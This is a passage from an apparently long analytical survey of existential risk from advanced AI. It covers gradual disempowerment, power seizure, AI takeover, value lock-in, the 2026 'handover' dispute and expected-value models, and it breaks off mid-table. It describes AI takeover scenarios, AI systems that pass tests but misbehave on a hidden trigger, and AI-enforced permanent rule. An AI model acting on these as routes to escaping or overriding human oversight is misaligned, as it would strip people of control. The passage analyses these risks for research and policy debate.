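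Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may still be wealthy, through investments or government payments, but almost all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and languages may benefit from modern technology but who have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities, and humanity may die out.

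In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in this scenario hardly fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse, but protest, political movements and new laws also create feedback that slows change. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people respond to what they believe is coming, just as customers who think a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

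This makes a smooth loss of human power unlikely, but resistance could still fail. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers have the most power before AI can replace them, which is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss. Krueger (2026), who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the gradual and sudden routes lead to the same end and calls for an international ban on more powerful AI.

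### Seizure of power by a few people

Kulveit and colleagues point out that states rely on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that this reliance has pushed governments to provide schools and extend political rights. An army and civil service of obedient machines would end that reliance and remove the chance that soldiers and officials might refuse orders.

A small group that controlled the most capable AI could exploit this, whether it ran a company, a government or a faction within one. The group would first need a lead in weapons, cyberattacks or production that nobody else could match. It could then push aside the existing authorities and use AI to watch for resistance. 80,000 Hours counts this as an existential risk from AI if the group could also keep its power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026)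 cites writers who think the first country to build superintelligence could take over the world.

The lead might not last. Rendall and colleagues mention other analysts who expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly, and the poor security that worries Christiano would make espionage easier. Theft would reduce the danger posed by the lead, but it would also put dangerous systems into more hands.

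The group must also be able to control its own AI. If it lost control after disarming everyone else, the AI would be in charge. Better methods for making AI obey would reduce the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, which doesn't do what people want. But they could also increase the risk that a few people use AI to seize power, unless laws and technical safeguards limit who can give it orders.

### AI-assisted weapons

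AI could also lead to catastrophe by making older kinds of weapons more dangerous. In the biological scenario, AI helps a state or terrorist group create a new pathogen, somebody releases it, and it spreads faster than anyone can respond. 80,000 Hours worries that automated research could produce new weapons faster than protections against them. An AI system that was good only at biology might be enough to cause such a catastrophe.

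AI could lead to nuclear war by making a government fear losing its deterrent. Countries with nuclear weapons deter attack by ensuring that some of their missiles would survive a first strike. Rendall and colleagues report concerns that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence so good that retaliation would fail. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But a government that merely believed it was about to lose its deterrent might strike first in a crisis.

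Governments might also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and a weaker state that felt it was falling behind might be tempted to do so. An enemy might then trick the AI, or the AI might overlook something a person would understand.

The last step is the hardest in both scenarios. A war or pandemic that kills most of humanity is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recover. In an interview with Read, Bostrom said that many collapses would not qualify, because a new civilisation might rise hundreds or thousands of years later. Weapons are a less direct threat to the endowment than an AI takeover, because an AI, unlike a virus, might hunt for survivors. Weapons could still contribute to the other scenarios. After a war, for example,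 frightened people might accept a dictatorship or hand more decisions to machines.

### How AI could secure the future

Most hopeful scenarios begin with AI that does what people want. Such AI could first help to end the other existential risks. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, help countries avoid war and advise them on the likely results of major decisions. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could monitor arms-control agreements and perhaps help states to make promises they cannot break. If the remaining risk became very small and stayed small, humanity could survive long enough to settle other galaxies. However, a race to build such AI could itself start a war or lead companies to neglect safety.

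AI could also remove limits on science and wealth. 80,000 Hours argues that growth has always depended on how fast people could produce and apply new ideas. If one AI could replace an engineer, there might be enough computing power to run from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. In medicine, Bostrom imagines doctors regrowing the brain cells that Alzheimer's disease destroys.

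Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still be procured, produced and put into everyday use. Faster progress also adds almost nothing to the endowment unless it makes civilisation safer or people would never have made the same progress without AI.

Settling space is perhaps the clearest candidate for something people could not do alone. Armstrong and Sandberg's design depends on machines that work without human help, and they would have to keep their purpose for billions of years. If their values were wrong from the start or changed on the way, the machines would spread those values wherever they settled.

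AI might also improve those values. Rendall and colleagues say that AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental limits that distort decisions. An AI adviser could trace the consequences of a policy, find contradictions in someone's principles or point out that a society was ignoring a serious harm. This could help a society avoid the kind of dystopia Ord describes, in which such a harm is never recognised.

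Good moral advice is difficult to tell from bad. Doctors can test a new drug in a trial, and mathematicians can check a proof, but no comparable test exists for a claim about what people ought to value. The skills that make an AI a good adviser would also help it manipulate people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could search systematically for psychological weaknesses, and people under that influence might feel wiser while losing the ability to judge for themselves.

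### The cost of never building advanced AI

If the best futures depend on advanced AI, never building it would mean giving them up. Humanity might continue for 100,000 years much as it lives now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed everyone. By Newberry's figures, a million years on Earth allows about 10¹⁴ lives, compared with 10⁴⁵ biological lives in the affectable universe. Measured by the number of lives, permanent stagnation is almost as great a loss as extinction.

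Bostrom adds that doing without superintelligence is also risky. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects the existential risk from technologies other than AI to grow.

The main reply is that hardly anyone wants to wait forever. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and propose a treaty with no end date, but according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants companies to pause progress on the most advanced AI until security and alignment are ready.

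A long delay would forfeit very little of the endowment. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests waiting as long as 1,000 years, which by Ord's figures would put about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of range. The essay also argues that humanity could probably manage other threats to its survival in the meantime, because nearly all the danger over such a period comes from human activity, and a world able to enforce a lasting pause on AI could probably control other dangerous technologies too.

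This second argument is weaker than the first. A ban on advanced AI might succeed because few factories can make the necessary chips, whereas a small laboratory might be enough to make a dangerous virus. A temporary ban could also become permanent if it created a powerful authority with an interest in keeping it. People who favour a pause therefore need a plan for both enforcing and ending it.

People now alive have a stronger complaint against a long pause, since most of them would not live to see it end. Bostrom takes their point of view in his paper and, as he says in the forum version, sets aside which timing would minimise existential risk. Häggström calls the paper's case for moving quickly "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Much of this dispute is about how to weigh existing people against possible future people, so better forecasts would not settle it.

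### Survival with a sliver of the resources

AI might take over almost everything and leave humanity a comfortable place to live. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers this a likely result of current AI development. An AI trained on human writing might care about people at least slightly, and that might be enough because looking after them would take so few of its resources. The essay compares this to finding a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people would leave alone if doing so were safe and took few resources.

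A reader of the essay replied with an analogy from Yudkowsky. Leaving enough sunlight for the Earth would take about as small a share of a superintelligence's resources as a couple of dollars would take of a billionaire's wealth, but billionaires do not give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. The arithmetic is about right, since the Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, equivalent to $2 for somebody with $4 billion. The essayist answered that billionaires cannot meet every request, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case that many kinds of mind might care about. Another reader thought the balance very fragile, since AI that cared slightly less would let people die out and AI that cared slightly more would share power.

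Newberry estimates that if the AI leaves humanity the whole Solar System, it could support about 10²⁷ biological lives, ten trillion times as many as on Earth. All of those lives might be excellent, but they would be no more than a billionth of a billionth of the biological lives that the affectable universe could support. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, this future loses nearly all the possible value. Kulveit and colleagues similarly call relative disempowerment an "enormous loss of human potential" even if living standards never fall.

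That judgement changes if the AI uses the other galaxies well. Even if humans lost control of the endowment, an AI ruler could fill it with flourishing people or other happy minds. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company says that permanent rule by an AI is not his preferred outcome but is much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. The idea has since become controversial. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has denied supporting it, but Williams (2026) disputes his denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*.

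Christiano rejects any such bargain. He told his Toronto audience that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. Whether that is a large loss depends on how much self-determination matters in itself, compared with the lives it makes possible. Someone with a person-affecting view may care more about losing self-determination than about losing the galaxies, because it would affect people now alive, who had no prospect of living in other galaxies.

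### AI successors

In a more extreme case, humans disappear and AI systems inherit the endowment. Under the definitions, the end of *Homo sapiens* is not a catastrophe in itself. Convergence Analysis quotes Bostrom's reason: membership of a biological species doesn't correspond to what we have reason to value. Ord focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He says "humanity" should also cover any new moral agents that humans create.

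The value of a future with AI successors therefore depends first on whether they are sentient, meaning that they can have experiences that feel good or bad. If they aren't, and they create no one who is, almost all of that value is lost. If they are sentient, the outcome also depends on their welfare. It could be as good as a human future or better if their lives are rich and happy, but worse than an empty universe if they suffer.

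Even a good succession could involve a terrible wrong. Killing eight billion people to make room for happier minds would still be mass murder, although it might count as a small loss if only total future welfare mattered. A voluntary change over many generations, in which people became digital or had fewer children, would avoid that wrong. Some people also want the successors to carry on something of human culture. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts alien AIs as part of humanity's future only if that future, on reflection, would accept them as a good part of it.

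Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is sentient, so replacing humanity with machines would be a gamble. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that the machines are sentient, and that their future would be as good as ours if they are and worth nothing if they aren't. Replacing us would then remove 90 per cent of the future's expected value. That would count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's version of the 2015 definition, even if the machines later turned out to be happy.

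### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the three definitions of existential catastrophe to these outcomes.

| Outcome | Extinction | Loss of potential | Loss of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover or weapons kill everyone, and nothing of value follows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War or disease causes a collapse, with recovery likely | No | No | Only if the chance of no recovery is large |
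| People gradually lose influence but live well | No | Yes, if nobody can reverse it | Yes, if the future becomes much worse, though no single event may mark the loss |
| A few people seize power, with a slight chance of escape | No | Disputed | Yes, if life under them is worth far less |
| People live well on a sliver, and AI wastes the rest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity never builds advanced AI | Not until a later disaster | Yes, if stagnation is permanent | Only if building it had good prospects |
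| Happy AI successors replace humans | Only if they don't count as our descendants | No | No, if their future is as good as ours |
| Unfeeling AI successors replace humans | Only if they don't count as our descendants | Yes | Yes |

The extinction definition can miss even a universe of unfeeling machines, if those machines are our descendants.

Whether never building AI would be a catastrophe depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a good AI future is worth 100, a failed one 0 and permanent stagnation without AI 1. If building AI has a 50 per cent chance of success, a permanent ban lowers expected value from 50 to 1 and is a catastrophe. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the ban leaves expected value unchanged at 1. Optimists and pessimists about alignment can therefore use the same definition of catastrophe and disagree about whether a ban would be one.

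### From possible to probable

Even if nobody knows how likely a scenario is, it can show that an outcome is possible and where people could intervene. Christiano's story suggests improving security at AI companies, and the story of gradual disempowerment suggests protecting people's political influence while employers still need their work.

The probability of a scenario is found by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. If each of Carlsmith's six steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all six is about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 74 per cent, and at 50 per cent, below 2 per cent. Modest disagreements about each step therefore become a large disagreement about the result. This is harder to notice in a detailed scenario, because each added event makes the story more vivid while lowering its probability.

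Judging each scenario separately can also make the total risk look too small. Avoiding disaster requires every scenario to fail, so a weak link in each one doesn't show that there is little to fear. Five independent scenarios with a 5 per cent chance each would give about a 23 per cent chance that at least one leads to disaster. The real scenarios are not independent, since reliable control over AI would make a takeover by AI less likely but a seizure of power by people easier. The list also leaves out any scenarios that nobody has thought of.

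Jedlička argues that expectations about AI can change what happens, much as the bank's customers bring about the failure they fear. Governments that find a takeover scenario convincing might slow down together, which would make a takeover less likely, or each might decide that it must build superintelligence before its rivals do.

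## Technical argument: whether AI could make an outcome permanent

A bad transition to advanced AI would lose very little of the endowment if people could later undo its effects, because even a thousand-year delay puts almost none of the reachable galaxies out of range. A good transition would also achieve little if its benefits faded. Suppose a reform makes every century better, but the improvement shrinks by 1 per cent per century. Its total value over all time would equal 100 centuries at full strength. An improvement that never faded would be worth 100,000 times as much over the ten million centuries for which the Earth should stay habitable.

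Longtermists call this the worry that the effects of our actions "wash out", and many treat extinction as the one exception. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. Like Grilo, he thinks another species would more likely than not replace us if most other mammals survived. Even if no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50 per cent. If these replacements were as good as us on average, preventing extinction would be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears, and would mainly affect who uses the endowment. An AI that overthrew humanity would probably build a civilisation too. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the distant future must therefore believe that one civilisation can stay worse than another for a very long time.

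*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that AI could make such differences last. It defines a feature of the future as locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has fallen sharply. Ord had defined lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change, which leaves out a dictator who could change course at any time but never will. The newer definition includes the dictator, but also a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

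They argue that an institution with AGI could store a detailed set of values, act on them faithfully and stop anyone or anything from interfering.

### Storing the values

Writing let people influence later generations, but it records too little to settle new questions. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a future institution could instead store its values as a mind, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. When a new question came up, the institution could start the mind and ask it.

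A digital mind is a long string of digits, and digits are easy to protect from errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the value most of them give. If each copy of a digit has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Machines can protect calculations similarly, by running each step several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* operations then takes a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is huge.

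This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would also keep copies around the world and replace any it lost.

### Acting on them faithfully

Even with a perfect record of its founders' wishes, an institution still has to carry them out. Human institutions depend on people who also want status, money or a quiet life. An institution run by AI could avoid this if its founders could align the AI with their values, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and it would not have to outperform less carefully designed systems, because a dominant institution could ban them. Its values could also differ slightly from the founders', since even their grandchildren's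 values would. If people fail to solve even this easier problem, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI, which might also be permanent.

Even an AI that starts with the right values has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change those values. Error correction can't prevent this, because it protects data from damage, and these changes would happen while the system was working normally. Humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. AI systems that learn may do the same, rather than keep their goals in a separate file that new knowledge wouldn't change.

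The proposed remedy is to give as little power as possible to systems that have been learning for a long time. The institution could reset its AI workers to a tested state after each task and have less-experienced copies supervise them. For important decisions, it could start many fresh copies of the original mind, show each one the evidence in a different order and compare their answers. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

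Majority voting removes random drift, but it is much weaker against mistakes that every copy shares. Identical minds that meet the same persuasive argument may all change in the same direction. Testing can also miss flaws, because a system might behave well except when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to recognise but too hard for the testers to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever it meets an input like this, or reading its intentions from its internal computations. They think the second method would probably be possible with enough investment, but they are far from certain.

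As a last resort, the institution could avoid difficult questions by banning any philosophy that unsettled its AI, or by halting technological progress so that no unfamiliar dilemma arose. But a civilisation that halted progress too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. Careful reflection might also lead all minds to similar moral conclusions, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values.

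*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody can write a complete utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a value, because no physically possible computer could evaluate every situation that might arise. But lock-in doesn't need a complete formula. Constitutions are incomplete too, and they still govern as long as someone has the authority to interpret them. A stored mind could fill the gaps, and its rulings could exclude most other ways of running the world even if some of them were arbitrary.

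### Preventing disruption

Many past rulers wanted their regimes to last forever, and all of them failed. Finnveden and colleagues consider why they failed and how AI could remove each cause of failure.

| Source of instability | Past example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when Germany lost the war | A world government, or an alliance with no serious rival, would have no foreign enemies |
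| Death and succession | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | AI does not age, and its copies can survive accidents and assassinations |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could control new technologies until there were few left to invent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | AI soldiers and officials would stay loyal, and AI could watch everyone else |

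Removing just one of these causes might have little effect. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist powers, but an analysis by Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. AI could remove several causes at once. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training AI imitations of himself and using them to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. Such a regime might not need to watch its citizens if it could design future generations to support it.

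Natural disasters would threaten such an institution less than they threaten us. Ord puts the natural existential risk to humanity at about one in 10,000 per century, which would add up to a 63 per cent chance of such a catastrophe over a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and a civilisation of machines could run on nuclear power until sunlight returned.

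Surveillance on the necessary scale would have been unaffordable in 2022. Finnveden and colleagues note that computing power comparable to a human brain then cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock, with one AI per person, would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would drop below $20 trillion in twenty years, and AI might make the world much richer in the meantime. A dominant institution might also need far less surveillance if it could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The main uncertainty is cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world.

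Another objection is that a society refusing to change will lose to competitors that keep adapting. The reply is that this happens only when the competitors start nearly equal. AI might also make a society's values matter less to its success. If AI can pursue any goal equally well, a religious state and a commercial one could have equally good AI engineers and generals.

That reply works better for some forms of lock-in than others. A society that bans research to protect its values also gives up useful inventions, however good its engineers are. To stay in power, it would have to hold everyone else back too, so it depends heavily on having no rivals. MacAskill describes how such a society could also survive if defence became permanently easier than attack. If no one could conquer a defended star system, even a backward society could keep the stars it already had. Castles and trenches favoured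 defenders only for a while, but in a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything, attackers could no longer count on a new weapon to overcome defences.

### How long lock-in could last

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution of this kind could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid and the argument about faithful action less certain. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because even a completely stagnant civilisation could last that long. Over billions of years, the most likely threat is a powerful alien civilisation. Setting aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

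Lasting that long would require extraordinary reliability. An institution with a one in a million chance of collapse each year would last a million years on average. To have a good chance of surviving for a trillion years, it would need an average yearly risk below one in a trillion.

These claims are about what people could build, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether they will. Perhaps hardly anyone would create an institution that its founders could never change. Stability might also be good. A society could make basic human rights permanent, or protect its political system from every change except those made by voters.

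MacAskill is more willing to estimate likelihood and expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in the future's value. Most of that third comes from things other than extinction or AI takeover. One reason is "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Twenty such periods would last about ten million years. But the government would have to succeed every time. With a 99 per cent chance each time, it would have about an 82 per cent chance of completing all twenty periods, but at 95 per cent this falls to 36 per cent. The strategy therefore works only if holding on to power becomes easier with practice.

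### Colonies that can never report back

A civilisation that spreads far enough will lose contact with most of its colonies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates when this happens. He treats the radius of the affectable universe, *R*<sub>max</sub> (16.6 billion light years in his calculation), as a budget. A ship travelling a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of light speed takes as long as light would take to go *R*/*v*, so the trip uses up *R*/*v* of the budget. Each message between the colony and home then uses up another *R*. If there is time for exactly *n* messages,

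*R*/*v* + *nR* = *R*<sub>max</sub>

The greatest distance that allows *n* messages is therefore *vR*<sub>max</sub>/(1 + *vn*). Since volume is proportional to the cube of distance, the share of the civilisation's final volume within that range is 1/(1 + *vn*)³. The table applies this formula to several speeds.

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Share that can never signal home | Share that can signal home and get a reply |
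|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 83% | 6% |
| 99% | 87% | 4% |

If the civilisation expands faster than about 26 per cent of light speed, most of it will never be able to get a signal back to its home galaxy. Nearby colonies could still hold long conversations. The closest large galaxy outside the Local Group, about six million light years away, is near enough for roughly 2,770 messages.

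The same limit applies to instructions from home. If a colony is too far away to report back, no message sent from home after its founding would ever reach it. MacAskill suggests that probes could build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for further instructions. At these distant colonies, the telescopes could receive only instructions sent before the probes arrived.

Lock-in doesn't require governing distant galaxies from a capital, which the loss of contact would make impossible. Finnveden and colleagues expect each expedition to carry its own copy of the original values, along with rules for settling disagreements if colonies meet. They also count the moment when independent groups set off in different directions, with no way to coordinate afterward, as a lock-in event in itself. On this view, the decision falls around the time of launch, because nobody at home can later correct whatever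 is wrong with the values on board.

Isolation does make value drift harder to control. A distant colony would have to interpret its values without the central authority that would settle difficult cases closer to home. If probes reached 762 million galaxies, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design, and each galaxy's colony had a one in a million chance of drifting, about 760 galaxies would end up with different values. The loss would be tiny if every colony kept to its own galaxy, but it could be large if those few could conquer the rest.

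Isolation also affects the motive for expansion. As Olson points out, an AI that cared only about its home planet would have no reason to found colonies that could never send anything back. Expansion would continue indefinitely if each new colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, even if values changed along the way. Continued growth is therefore no evidence that a civilisation has kept its original purpose.

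### Decisions that might be fixed early

Several decisions could become permanent long before any space probe leaves. The first is who controls AGI, since whoever does could decide the others. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing any dictatorship built on AGI and, more generally, slowing the intelligence explosion to give people more time to decide.

A world government or a set of treaties that AI enforces might follow. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a global constitution with no outside competitors might last an extremely long time. One safeguard is to make new global institutions explicitly temporary. The satellite organisation Intelsat began this way in the 1960s, under interim agreements that its members later replaced. An expiry date doesn't help if the institution can use its term to make itself permanent, as in MacAskill's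 example of escape velocity.

The status of digital beings could become fixed because people will design them. A society that treated them as property could build them to accept being property, so that they would never demand rights the way other oppressed groups have. MacAskill worries about moral progress more generally, since it may depend on each generation growing up with views its parents did not choose.

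Rights to space resources may matter most for the endowment, since almost everything in it lies outside the solar system. If star systems are easy to defend, the first owners could keep them forever. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever had the most power when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Owners might later trade or give away some of their stars, but the first allocation would still shape the final one.

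### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In the autumn of 2026, AI leaders began to argue in public about whether people should stay in control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October and published it in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). Ball said that much of the industry expects AI to replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good.

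Some people think it would be good to let an AI choose humanity's direction. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI do this if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Alexander suggests simply asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also quoted Amodei saying in February that "life-critical" decisions should go to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that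 the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing government to AI but thinks that letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

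Amodei's distinction matters for permanence because people can usually take a single task back. Someone who dislikes a self-driving car can drive again, but a government of loyal machines might be impossible to remove. Many separate tasks, however, can add up to something close to government. Anthropic says that Claude was already writing over 90 per cent of the company's code in September and is speeding up work on the next model (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). If AI also ran the army, the power supply and the research needed to check AI, people might still have the legal right to end the arrangement but no practical way to do so.

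*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that most AI companies don't want a handover but argues that none has a stable alternative. Not building superintelligence is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak to use AI to monitor other AI and keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. Another alternative, in principle, is a stable institution that voters could still change. Its AI would have to carry out election results even when it was sure the voters had made a mistake.

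## Formal models: how risk, delay and future safety trade off

A good outcome that would last for millions of years is worth a long wait, provided people survive it. Several writers have built simple mathematical models of this trade-off. The models show which assumptions favour speed and which favour caution, but they can't show how dangerous AI is, because the probabilities are themselves assumptions.

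### The price of delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* begins with an apparent case for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ digital people at a time. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay forgoes about 10²⁹ lives. Bostrom's estimate for biological humans is ten trillion lives per second. On either estimate, settling space one second earlier seems to do more good than almost any charity.

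Including the risk of never settling space changes the result. Let *p* be the probability that humanity settles space, and *T* the number of years the settled galaxies would stay usable. Expected value is then proportional to *p* × *T*, and a delay of *d* years reduces it to *p* × (*T* − *d*). The number of lives per second multiplies both expressions, so it does not affect the comparison.

If *T* is a billion years, a 99 per cent chance of the whole period is worth the same as a certainty of 990 million years. This is the source of Bostrom's figure of ten million years of delay per percentage point. Raising the chance from 50 to 51 per cent offsets a delay of almost twenty million years, because a percentage point is a larger proportional increase when the chance is smaller.

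About one in five billion reachable galaxies slips out of reach each year. If that is the only loss from waiting, one percentage point of safety is worth about 50 million years of delay, since one per cent of five billion is 50 million. The ten-million-year figure is lower because it is based on a future with a fixed end, where each year of waiting uses up a billionth of the time available. The 50-million-year figure is for a future with plenty of time, where delay matters only because of the lost galaxies.

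If a civilisation could suffer both losses at once, a percentage point is worth about 8 million years. It would be worth about 43 million years if the stars stayed useful for 30 billion years, as in Bostrom's later estimate of digital lives. All of these periods are thousands of times longer than the 1,000-year pause that one essay proposed.

But these calculations leave out the danger of waiting. If a good AI transition would end the other existential risks, every year of delay prolongs exposure to them. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, notes that the Stern Review on the economics of climate change put the chance of human extinction at 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the estimate is at least ten times too high, in which case the same drop would take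 a century or more. So for someone who counts all future lives, the risk of wars and pandemics limits how long to wait, and the loss of galaxies hardly matters.

### When risk never falls

The trade-off in *Astronomical Waste* depends on the assumption that people who survive the present danger can expect the rest of the billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) drops that assumption and challenges two beliefs that many longtermists hold together: that existential risk this century is very high, say 20 per cent, and that reducing it has astronomical value.

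His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value, *v*. The risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and it never changes. The expected value of the future is the sum over all centuries:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20 per cent, this is 0.8/0.2, or four times the value of one century, and at 0.1 per cent it is 999 times.

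Suppose we halve this century's risk, from 20 to 10 per cent, without affecting later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century's value, *v*, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth another 4*v*. Survival is therefore worth 5*v*, and raising its probability by ten percentage points adds 0.5*v*.

In general, survival is worth *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving a risk of 2 per cent also gains 0.5*v*, because the smaller improvement in the odds protects a longer future. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only *v*, the value of one extra century.

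Pessimism looks worse still if we compare risk reductions of the same number of percentage points. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by one point gains 0.05*v*, the value of five years at the present level, while cutting a 2 per cent risk by one point gains ten times as much.

*High risk, low reward* also allows for centuries that become more valuable over time. If a civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed, the volume it has settled grows with the cube of time, and the value of each century might too. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, from 20 to 18 per cent, is then worth about 60*v*, compared with 0.1*v* when every century has the same value. The increase is modest because, at a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity would have only about a one in 70,000 chance of lasting another fifty centuries. If the risk were 0.2 per cent per century instead, the same proportional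 cut would be worth about 75 million *v*.

Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, from 20 to 18 per cent, gains only five-ninths of *v*, because humanity would still face nearly the same danger in each one.

### The time of perils

If existential risk is high now, the stakes are astronomical only if the risk later falls a long way and stays low. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the stage when a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power.

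Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and one in ten million per century afterwards. Survivors can then expect about ten million centuries, or a billion years. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, for an expected gain of a million *v*, compared with half of *v* if the risk stays at 20 per cent in later centuries. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds an expected 100,000 centuries, or ten million years. Bostrom's figure is the same because his trade makes the same assumption about what follows survival.

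The length of the dangerous period also matters. The table shows the gain, in multiples of *v*, from cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk stays at 20 per cent until the period ends. The one-century column uses the same formula as Thorstad's figures for longer periods.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
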